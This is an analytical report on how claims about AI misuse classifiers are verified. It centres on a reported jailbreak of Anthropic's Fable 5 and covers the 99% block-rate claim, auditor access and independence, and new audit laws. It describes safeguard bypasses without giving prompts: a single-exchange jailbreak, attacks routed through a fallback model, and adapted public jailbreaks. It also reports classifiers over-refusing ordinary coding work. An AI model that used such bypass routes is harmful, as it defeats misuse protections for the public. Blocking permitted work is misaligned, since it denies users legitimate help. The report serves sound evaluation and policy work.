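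Anthropic's evidence for the safeguards included the 1,000-hour bug bounty. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic put the total at thousands of hours of attacks by the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff, and said that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. Semafor's launch report attributed a stronger claim to Anthropic, that no hacker who tried to bypass the safeguards had succeeded, but Anthropic had disclosed a partial success in its system card. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

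Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the bypass while stress-testing the new model. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials to share its report, and at least five other companies had called by the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is unclear whether the other companies had findings of their own. CNAS refers to jailbreaks by Amazon and several other companies, while Anthropic understood that the government had received only one.

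Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, without explaining the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either version. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone. Willison, who was running a script to detect the cut-off, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

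The letter's legal grounds provide little information about the classifier. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied partly on the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the technology. Anthropic said the letter contained no details of the security concern. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared.

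On 26 June Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both versions. Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier.

### How serious was the bypass?

By 30 June, Anthropic had accepted that Amazon's technique got past the safeguards, but maintained that it had exposed only routine defensive work. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks, and those that could find the same vulnerabilities included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

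Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and largely agreed. She told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to the findings, because the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders need. Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, reported that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Anthropic's strongest models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so. This is in some tension with Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 as better at this work than any other model.

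The government's side is known mostly from unnamed officials. They called the source of the report a "highly credible trusted partner", and one person familiar with their thinking told Axios that Anthropic was overconfident and had dismissed the finding as isolated. An official said the administration did not consider other companies' models a comparable threat because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives the best public argument for the government's concern. Anthropic itself had judged the unprotected model too dangerous for general release, and if people could easily get past the safeguards, the public version would pose much the same danger.

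The two sides also seem to have disagreed about the facts. Public reports summarised by Mayer Brown described a bypass that gave access to abilities such as finding previously unknown vulnerabilities and writing working exploits. Anthropic described a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and Moussouris's account supports this. Amazon's report would probably settle this disagreement, but it isn't public.

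Anthropic's account also has a weakness. The company did not mention the exploit demonstration in its 12 June statement, only in its 30 June post. In early July, it published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, which includes developing exploits. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find is in a lower-risk category that the classifiers often allow. By Anthropic's own rules, the exploit demonstration looks like something the classifiers should have blocked, even if the rest of Amazon's results were mostly harmless.

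If eight other models can write the same exploit, the consequence of this miss is small, but an analyst using layer of protection analysis would still count it towards the classifier's probability of failure on demand.

The comparison with weaker models also can't resolve the government's main concern. It shows that the tasks in Amazon's report were easy, but not how well the technique would have worked on tasks that only a model like Mythos 5 can do. A tester could find out by using the technique on code with much harder flaws and comparing the results with those from Mythos 5. OpenAI made a similar comparison for GPT-5.6, measuring how much of the model's ability remained after a jailbreak. Neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have published one for Amazon's technique, so the description of the bypass as "narrow" is plausible but untested.

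### The "over 99%" claim

Anthropic trained the new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report and says that it blocks "the specific technique" in over 99% of cases, but doesn't define a case. The test could have repeated Amazon's original requests, or applied the technique to many pieces of software with varied wording. A classifier trained on examples of one technique should do well on the first kind of test, so the second would be better evidence that the repair works. Anthropic also doesn't say how many cases there were or who ran the test, though presumably Anthropic ran it itself.

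Even if the figure is correct, it covers only one technique. If attackers choose equally among ten techniques that each work half the time, a classifier that cuts one technique's success rate to 1% lowers the overall success rate only from 50% to about 45%.

overall miss rate before = 0.5

overall miss rate after = (9 × 0.5 + 0.01) / 10 ≈ 0.45

In a hypothetical case, the developer could truthfully report a 99% block rate for the repaired technique while attackers still succeeded 45% of the time. Fable 5's safeguards were probably much better than that. FAR.AI's later search, for example, found no universal jailbreak. But that evidence comes from a different test, and a 99% block rate for the repaired technique would add almost nothing to it.

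The system sends blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. Opus 4.8 might refuse, but if it answered, the user could get equivalent help. The 99% would then include blocked requests that Opus 4.8 had answered. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a software blogger's post (paddo, 2026), every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of the later Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. To measure whether attackers get help, a verifier should therefore grade the final answer, whichever model wrote it.

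Anthropic says that in the rare cases the new classifier misses, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. This separate claim about harm depends on the grader, and Anthropic hasn't published the answers or the grading instructions.

Anthropic admitted that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. Debugging and fixing simple vulnerabilities are on its July list of benign uses, so these are false refusals by the company's own definition. According to Kahn, Moussouris had written that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. If the 99% figure is right, she was too pessimistic about blocking this one technique, but the rise in false refusals supports her prediction about defenders.

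Users complained in July that Fable 5 had become less capable. paddo reports that an outside benchmarking company took a day to establish that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic published a direct comparison of the successor models, Fable 5.1 and the less restricted Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, because its cyber safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The same comparison for Fable 5 before and after the repair would have measured how much the new classifier reduced performance for users.

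### CAISI's unpublished test

In its post of 30 June, Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". That sentence is the only public record of a government tester's verdict. CAISI does not appear to have published its own account.

CAISI may not have been free to publish one. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to stop publishing its reports. The news came out on the day Anthropic launched Fable 5, so the instruction was not a response to the dispute. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and another official, asking them to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI's silence is therefore no reason to think that it disagreed with Anthropic.

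A reader can confirm some of the surrounding events. The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* reports that CAISI took part in talks with Anthropic on 15 June, and the Commerce Department, which CAISI belongs to, later withdrew the controls. Commerce would have had little reason to do so if its own testers had found the new safeguards useless, but the withdrawal doesn't show how well the classifier works. In the statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of diversion risks by the department's export-control bureau. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that the decision followed promises by Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively. Commerce may have been responding to the classifier,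 the promises, or both.

Outsiders can't check CAISI's test, because Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks CAISI tried, what access it had, whether it looked for new techniques or whether it confirmed the 99% figure. "Extraordinarily strong" has no stated scale and may be Anthropic's wording rather than CAISI's. The verdict also covers the old safeguards, which Amazon had already bypassed. Safeguards with a known bypass can evidently still be called extraordinarily strong, so the phrase doesn't show how much the new classifier improved them.

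Press reports made the endorsement sound more official than the evidence supports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* called the safeguards "US-approved" in a heading, although it attributed CAISI's verdict to Anthropic. The government's role in testing before launch is also uncertain. In Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to Anthropic says the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, but a source close to the company told Axios only that the government had received notice and had not objected. Not objecting is much weaker than approving, and both accounts come from Anthropic's side.

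### The five audit questions

Anthropic did not state the classifier's function precisely until after the dispute. Its July list sorts cyber requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and gives examples of each. A tester can use the list to label requests and decide which ones the classifier should have blocked. However, the list does not specify a maximum miss rate. Its rule on finding vulnerabilities also depends on what other widely available models can find, so the baseline changes over time, as it does in the severity frameworks.

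The second question is whether the test resembled a real demand. Amazon's test was more realistic than a fixed list of prompts would have been, because its researchers chose their own approach and tried it on the released model. Anthropic's main claim before launch was about universal jailbreaks. A bypass found within days doesn't contradict the thousands of hours spent without finding a universal one, but those hours were poor evidence about narrower failures. The "over 99%" test is weaker evidence because it started from an attack that Anthropic already knew about.

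The test results apply to different versions of the safeguards. The launch tests and Amazon's report cover the 9 June configuration. The 99% figure and FAR.AI's leaderboard results cover the July configuration, assuming Anthropic made no further changes before FAR.AI finished. By September, Fable 5.1 had looser rules on finding vulnerabilities, so its safeguards need a new test. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, which was the right comparison, but only people with CAISI's results can use it.

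Very few people could inspect the records. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Moussouris, an experienced outsider who explained her reasoning in public, but the administration didn't accept her as neutral. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that officials saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of her may have made matters worse. The government didn't offer a public technical review of its own. According to S&P Global (2026), Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. CNAS recommends a standing process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce a reported jailbreak, try variations and test it on other companies' models. That process would have addressed whether the technique was narrow and whether it gave attackers anything new,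 the two points in dispute here.

Anthropic has made promises about repeated testing but has not published a schedule. It will give government partners earlier access to models and safeguards, share the safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks so that officials can test them, and accept reports of Fable 5 jailbreaks through a new HackerOne programme. Its listed commitments do not include publishing the results of those tests.

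## Access, independence and legal duties of verifiers

Two outside parties reviewed evidence on Claude Fable 5's safeguards, but neither review settled the dispute. Anthropic had picked one reviewer, Moussouris, and officials did not accept her as neutral. The other, CAISI, is a government body, but officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing its reports. A verifier can be independent in one respect and dependent in another, so it helps to ask separately who pays the verifier, who chooses the tests, who controls access, who may publish the findings and who can require fixes.

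### Degrees of independence

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays the first evaluator it named, the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture had already announced a joint business group in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. That seems right, because an evaluator with such business could lose far more than its fee by offending the developer.

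Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a looser standard, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture could meet that standard and still have a strong reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

A verifier also needs to choose its own tests for a good result to be strong evidence. OpenAI supplied the malicious queries for AISI's test of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's role mattered little only because the safeguards failed.

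In most of the arrangements described so far, developers grant access voluntarily and could withdraw it from a tester whose last report they disliked. FAR.AI needed only paid accounts for its leaderboard, but developers can close those accounts too.

The right to publish varies even among one developer's evaluators. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report, describes three tiers at Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, is the only evaluator in the top tier and can publish its assessments without a veto. Evaluators in the middle tier have less access but can also publish without needing approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval before publishing. SecureBio's published terms don't let a developer remove unfavourable results, so the two accounts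 are consistent only if Anthropic's approval is limited to confidential material.

Even METR has to accept some redactions. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic can demand them only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may publicly describe what it had to leave out, as long as the description doesn't reveal the information. Such a description at least shows readers where the evidence has gaps.

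None of these verifiers can require a developer to fix the problems they find. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its work on GPT-5.6, but OpenAI alone decided when to launch.

### The functional-safety scale

Engineers who build safety systems use more independent assessors when the stakes are higher. IEC 61508, the general standard behind the process industry's IEC 61511, defines three grades of independence. An independent person takes no part in the work being assessed. An independent department is separate from the departments that do the work, and an independent organisation also has separate management and resources.

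For the design of a safety system, the minimum grade depends on the safety integrity level (SIL), a band of failure probabilities:

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Minimum independence of the assessor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | Person |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | Person or department |
| 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | Department or organisation |
| 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | Organisation |

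Where the table offers a choice, a complex design, new technology or a lack of experience with similar systems calls for the stricter grade.

Under IEC 61508, a misuse classifier with a claimed PFD of 0.05 would fall in SIL 1, so a colleague from outside the project could assess it. For earlier work such as hazard analysis, the standard bases the assessor's required independence on the possible consequences instead. If an accident could kill very many people, the assessor must come from an independent organisation. This consequence scale is the better guide for classifiers that guard against biological weapons, because a modest claimed PFD doesn't make the possible accident any smaller and no engineer has decades of experience with similar systems.

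The standard defines independence more narrowly than verification of AI classifiers requires. A large company with a properly separate assessment body can use its own staff as the independent organisation. The grades also don't specify who may publish findings, since a plant's assessor reports mainly to the operator and perhaps a regulator. With AI classifiers, the public often has only the information that the developer or the verifier publishes.

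### What each level of access can verify

An independent verifier with poor access may still be unable to check the claim at issue.

| Access | What a verifier can measure | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public product | The whole system's miss rate on chosen attacks, and its refusals of chosen harmless prompts | How much the classifiers contribute |
| Classifier scores | How close each request came to the threshold, and how far dangerous and harmless requests overlap | How often users send such requests |
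| Helpful-only model with classifiers running | The classifiers' own miss rate on chosen attacks | Whether account bans would have stopped the attacker |
| Logs of real traffic | The false-refusal rate, and how often the system flags or bans accounts | Dangerous requests that no safeguard flagged |

A verifier who sees a classifier's scores can distinguish systems that look identical to a customer. Suppose two classifiers, each with a blocking threshold of 0.5, block all 200 requests in a test. The first scores every request above 0.95, and the second scores them all between 0.51 and 0.60. A slightly better-disguised request would probably get past the second classifier, but someone who sees only the 200 blocks has no reason to prefer either.

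Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors of AI systems need more than black-box access, which only lets them send inputs and read outputs. With black-box access alone, auditors can't study a system's components separately, may draw misleading conclusions from the particular inputs they tested, and learn little about why a failure occurred. The researchers recommend white-box access, which includes a model's weights and activations, as well as access to documents, training details and the developer's own test results. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from its work with CAISI and AISI, where internal documents helped the testers focus on the most valuable targets.

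Developers reply that this material is dangerous or commercially valuable. Anthropic gives both reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work. These are good reasons not to publish a classifier's thresholds and known weaknesses, but weaker reasons to withhold them from a few vetted people. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms on the developer's premises, interfaces that let verifiers run deep tests without copying the weights, and contracts with penalties for leaks. These measures reduce the risk of a leak but don't eliminate it. They also tend to limit the work to a few organisations, which may all overlook the same attack.

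Under METR's arrangement with Anthropic, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and internal tools. They have about the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment team, and Anthropic staff may tell them almost anything. According to Punto Informatico, the exceptions are user data, legal data and details of model architecture.

METR can't directly measure false refusals in real traffic because its access excludes user data. Anthropic's staff could instead run an audited sample that METR designed, and remove personal details from the few flagged requests METR would have to read. METR would still have to watch Anthropic draw the sample or trust it to follow the instructions.

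Embedded evaluators can also learn about a developer's practices more easily than about its classifiers' error rates. Someone working in the office can find out that an engineer switched off a classifier, which test prompts might never reveal. But talking to the engineer won't show how many attacks the classifier misses. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

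*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale that would show such differences. Its four AI Assurance Levels range from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A level would describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how good the safeguard is, so an audit at the highest level could establish with high confidence that a classifier misses 40% of attacks.

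### Protection for outside researchers

Testers who use the public product don't need an invitation, but they often have to break its terms of service, which commonly forbid attempts to get past safeguards. The company can suspend the tester's account, and in the United States it might also sue under laws on computer misuse or on bypassing technical protections.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks developers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing vulnerabilities (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for the same work (a technical safe harbour).

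A criminal could claim to be a researcher. This is a minor problem for the legal promise, which covers only good-faith work and doesn't prevent prosecution of anyone who causes harm. The technical promise is riskier, because OpenAI relies on account bans to stop people while they are still developing a jailbreak. Longpre and colleagues propose that universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance, or that suspended researchers get a proper appeal.

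Exempting researchers from bans also means they test a weaker system than the one ordinary users face. A developer that exempted most researchers could still run a few trials with bans active, without telling the staff who enforce bans about those trials.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI offers some protection. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise to give some external evaluators free access to their models and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or publishing. The promise covers only these evaluators, who must respect conditions on matters such as user data and responsible disclosure.

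People inside a company may also need protection, because a verifier depends on what they are willing to say. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC story, reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says all three broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders cannot judge who is right from the public statements, but Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. That fear would make an embedded evaluator's work harder whoever is right.

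A new Illinois law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), would not clearly help in such a case. It protects certain safety employees who report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. They may report to state or federal authorities, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with the power to investigate, but the law does not list outside evaluators as recipients.

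### Matching the tested configuration to the deployed one

A verifier with excellent access can still test the wrong version of a model. AISI could not confirm the final fixes to GPT-5.5 because OpenAI had given it a misconfigured version. The problem is less obvious with GPT-5.6, where two versions have been in service at once.

A statement that "GPT-5.6 Sol" passed a test doesn't identify which version the tester used, because OpenAI has released two versions under that name. According to *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for an update of 6 August, people who chose GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT got a new August version, while Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and ChatGPT Work kept the July version. OpenAI split the smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in the same way.

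OpenAI applied the safeguards it had developed for the July models to the August ones. The August card has new results for the models' trained refusals but none for the classifiers, for which it refers readers to the July card. These are the shares of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers that OpenAI's graders judged not unsafe, with no classifiers running:

| Test prompts | July version | August version |
| --- | --- | --- |
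| Biology, severe | 94.3% | 95.4% |
| Biology, dual-use | 91.1% | 94.5% |
| Cyber, from production data | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| Cyber, synthetic | 99.8% | 98.2% |

Three of the four results improved, but on synthetic cyber prompts, unsafe answers rose from 0.2% to 1.8%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, so some of this increase may be chance. If the classifiers miss a tenth of the unsafe answers in both versions, the share of these prompts that get an unsafe answer past the classifiers rises from 0.02% to 0.18%, even though the classifiers haven't changed.

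The classifiers may also perform less well on one version than the other. An activation classifier depends on the model's activations, which change with further training. Even if the classifier's weights stay the same, the same request can get a different score on the August model than on the July model, and the old threshold may no longer be suitable. OpenAI may have checked or retrained the classifier for this reason, but the August card reports no result that would show it.

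The card's own tests also cover several configurations. OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for most use, but paying customers can choose higher ones. It ran the cyber capability tests on near-final versions of the August models, not the exact ones it released. Both choices are reasonable and OpenAI discloses them, but the combined results don't describe any single configuration. FAR.AI's attacks and AISI's rounds before the launch predate the August version, so they aren't direct evidence about what ChatGPT users have had since.

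To match a test to a product, a verifier would need a version record with at least the following:

- the exact model version, and every product and type of account that uses it
- the version and threshold of each classifier, and the policy it enforces
- the system prompt, the reasoning setting and any fallback model
- the rules for bans, and any exemptions for trusted users
- the times at which each combination entered and left service, and who approved the change

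The developer could keep this record confidential and still let others refer to it. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. A tester could print the hash of the version record in its report, and an auditor could later confirm that the developer's record is still the same. (The record should include a long random number, so that nobody can recover a threshold by guessing.)

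A matching hash proves only that the record is unchanged; the system itself may have changed. Running a fixed, secret set of texts through the classifiers at intervals is an inexpensive way to check for such changes. If a change alters the verdict on 1% of similar texts, a set of 300 will contain at least one altered verdict about 95% of the time.

P(at least one change) = 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The texts should include complete answers written in advance, because having a model write new answers each time would itself cause differences in the results. For activation classifiers, the same model version would also have to process the texts. Verifiers should also repeat a few tests from ordinary accounts, to rule out special treatment of accounts the developer knows belong to testers.

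### What the law requires

Several new laws and promises provide for outside checks, but none of them sets a maximum miss rate or false-refusal rate.

| Instrument | Outside check | Applies from | Does it reach classifier performance? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | The Commission may evaluate a model | August 2026 | It can, case by case |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit of compliance | January 2028 | Mostly through the developer's own framework |
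| California SB 813 | State designation of verifiers | Criteria due by January 2028 | Only if a developer volunteers |
| California AB 1405 | Registration and conduct rules for auditors | January 2029 | No performance test |
| White House accord | Voluntary use of an outside auditor | September 2026 | No stated requirement |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest models to carry out and document adversarial tests and to mitigate systemic risks. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model through an interface or to its source code. Article 93 lets it require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine providers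 up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can demand access and require a repair, but the Act doesn't schedule routine tests of each classifier. The Commission evaluates a model to investigate a systemic risk, or when it doesn't have enough information to judge compliance. The Act also provides for evaluations of models, while a misuse classifier is usually a separate component. The Commission would have a good argument for including the classifier whenever a developer relies on it to keep a model's risks acceptable.

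From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require any developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above a set amount of training computation to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, finds that neither California nor New York requires such audits.

The Illinois provisions give the auditor a fairly strong position. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

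But the auditor checks compliance, not performance. The law requires a developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks, including how it uses third parties to assess whether the mitigations work. If the developer promises in its framework that fewer than 2% of attacks in a defined test will succeed, the auditor can check that figure. If it promises "robust classifiers", the auditor can confirm little more than that the classifiers exist. Because a developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework, the law gives it some reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

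Another provision may apply more directly to classifier claims. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An invented block rate for a biological-weapons classifier would probably break this rule, but an honest figure from a weak test probably would not. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation (0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered) and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties.

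The law also covers less misuse than developers' classifiers do. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it includes cyberattacks by a model only when there is no meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directs a jailbroken model step by step seems to fall outside this definition, and so would most of the conduct at issue in the Fable 5 dispute. Developers must publish a new report for a substantially modified model, but they define "substantially modified" themselves, and changing a classifier's threshold may not count as modifying the model.

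California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulates verifiers. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, presents it as the first state framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, but the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire a verifier. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations. Applicants must disclose the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, which could eventually help to standardise classifier tests. Designated organisations' annual reports to the state cover their methods and finances rather than their findings.

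An earlier draft allowed a "covered audit" to be an assessment against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California State Assembly analysis. In the final version, a covered audit examines only the internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law.

The companion law creates a public register of AI auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit from 1 January 2029 without registering. Auditors must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. Their reports must list material gaps in the evidence or access they had, so an auditor who never saw the classifier's thresholds would have to record that. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

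AB 1405 also forbids auditors from evaluating a control that they materially designed or developed. This could affect classifier testing, because testers often help developers improve their safeguards, as FAR.AI did with OpenAI's GPT-5. Reporting a jailbreak probably doesn't count as designing the classifier that later blocks it, but recommending a new architecture might. A tester who also wanted to conduct covered audits would need to keep the two kinds of work separate.

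Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the California laws are a first step towards audit requirements, and she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". How useful those requirements are for checking claims about classifiers will depend largely on whether they include measured error rates.

### Pledges and the White House accord

Developers' promises have progressed faster than the laws, but they are easier to withdraw. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by Formosa Deportiva. A company could honour the accord by hiring an accounting firm to review its internal procedures, without letting anyone test a classifier.

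Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October. METR can publish on risks, incidents and practices, so it could test the classifiers and report on how well they work, though Anthropic did not promise in the announcement that METR would do so.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for a first phase of embedded assessments by four organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the pledge that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, whose terms are weaker than Altman's pledge, and Mowshowitz takes the company's silence about the pledge as a sign of retreat.

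None of the three assessors mainly tests misuse safeguards. Apollo Research is best known for studying deception by AI models, Goodfire for interpreting their internal workings, and METR for measuring what they can do on long tasks. Goodfire's methods could be useful for examining activation classifiers. But unless OpenAI's agreements include tests of misuse safeguards, checking its classifier claims will still depend on the institutes, private testers and bounties that were doing so before the pledges.

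## Whether test results can support a failure probability

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) needs a probability of failure on demand (PFD) for each safeguard. A verifier's test measures only how often a classifier failed against the attacks the verifier tried. Some researchers doubt that such a result can yield a probability when the demands come from people trying to beat the safeguard.

### The case against a number

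Applied to misuse classifiers, the argument has four steps:

1. A PFD describes a safeguard that faces demands from a fairly stable process, such as pressure surges in a vessel.
2. Attackers choose their demands and prefer those they expect to work.
3. Attackers learn from failure and share what works, so the mix of demands keeps changing.
4. The failure rate in a test therefore need not predict the failure rate in use.

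Much of this case appears in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993). Littlewood and colleagues point out that a reliability figure describes a system together with its environment. Engineers describe the environment with an operational profile, which gives the probability of each input the system might receive, and anyone who knows the profile can draw test inputs from it. Littlewood and colleagues argue that security never has a fixed profile, because attackers abandon methods that fail and invent new ones. Even failed attempts have value, since someone who has tried most of the possible passwords could sell the list to another attacker. Some weaknesses also make further breaches easy after the first, so breaches come in clusters.

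Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, add that attackers may read the defender's estimates. In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker knows the ranking and picks the middle one, because the defender has probably prepared for the top two and the bottom two may not work. The ranking is wrong because the attacker used it to choose. Public test results for AI safeguards could have a similar effect, since Timm and colleagues warn that attackers who fail with one model can try another.

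### How well each step holds up

Analysts already apply layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to demands that are far from stable. They give an operator who answers an alarm a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, although the operator's reliability varies enormously with stress. Littlewood and colleagues also doubt their own objection, because an unforeseen input surprises the system's owner whether an attacker or nature produced it. They recommend treating a security probability as a degree of belief that depends on what somebody knows. This interpretation doesn't require a stable process.

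Rios and Rios Insua, in a paper on terrorism risk, describe a dispute on this point between Brown and Cox and a group led by Ezell, which defends conventional methods. Ezell's group sees no fundamental difference between judging probabilities for terrorism and for engineered systems. Brown and Cox reply with an example in which an attacker's plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. A defender who expects plan B and protects only against it would save 540,000 lives on average. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B will work, there is a 40% chance that the attacker switches to plan A, and splitting the defences between the two plans would save 576,000. Brown and Cox accept that a defender can model what an attacker might learn. Their example is therefore a reason not to assume that a failure rate measured in tests will hold in use, but it doesn't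 rule out every estimate of failure probability.

Misusers vary widely. Timm and colleagues cite lone individuals who used AI models to plan shootings and bombings, and states that used them for cyberattacks. Skilled attackers choose their requests to get past the classifier, but many misusers probably ask plainly, rephrase once or twice and give up. A test with plain and lightly disguised requests should predict the failure rate for this second group fairly well, though nobody appears to have measured what share of misusers they are.

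Attackers share methods online, but FAR.AI adapted most of the techniques it collected because it expected developers to have blocked the exact prompts that are widely shared. Someone who copies a famous jailbreak may therefore gain little from it unless they understand why it worked and can build a new version. Fast repairs also limit the damage. In the hypothetical system that Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer retrains its safeguards on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours, so a novice who can use only a few answers a day gets little from each jailbreak.

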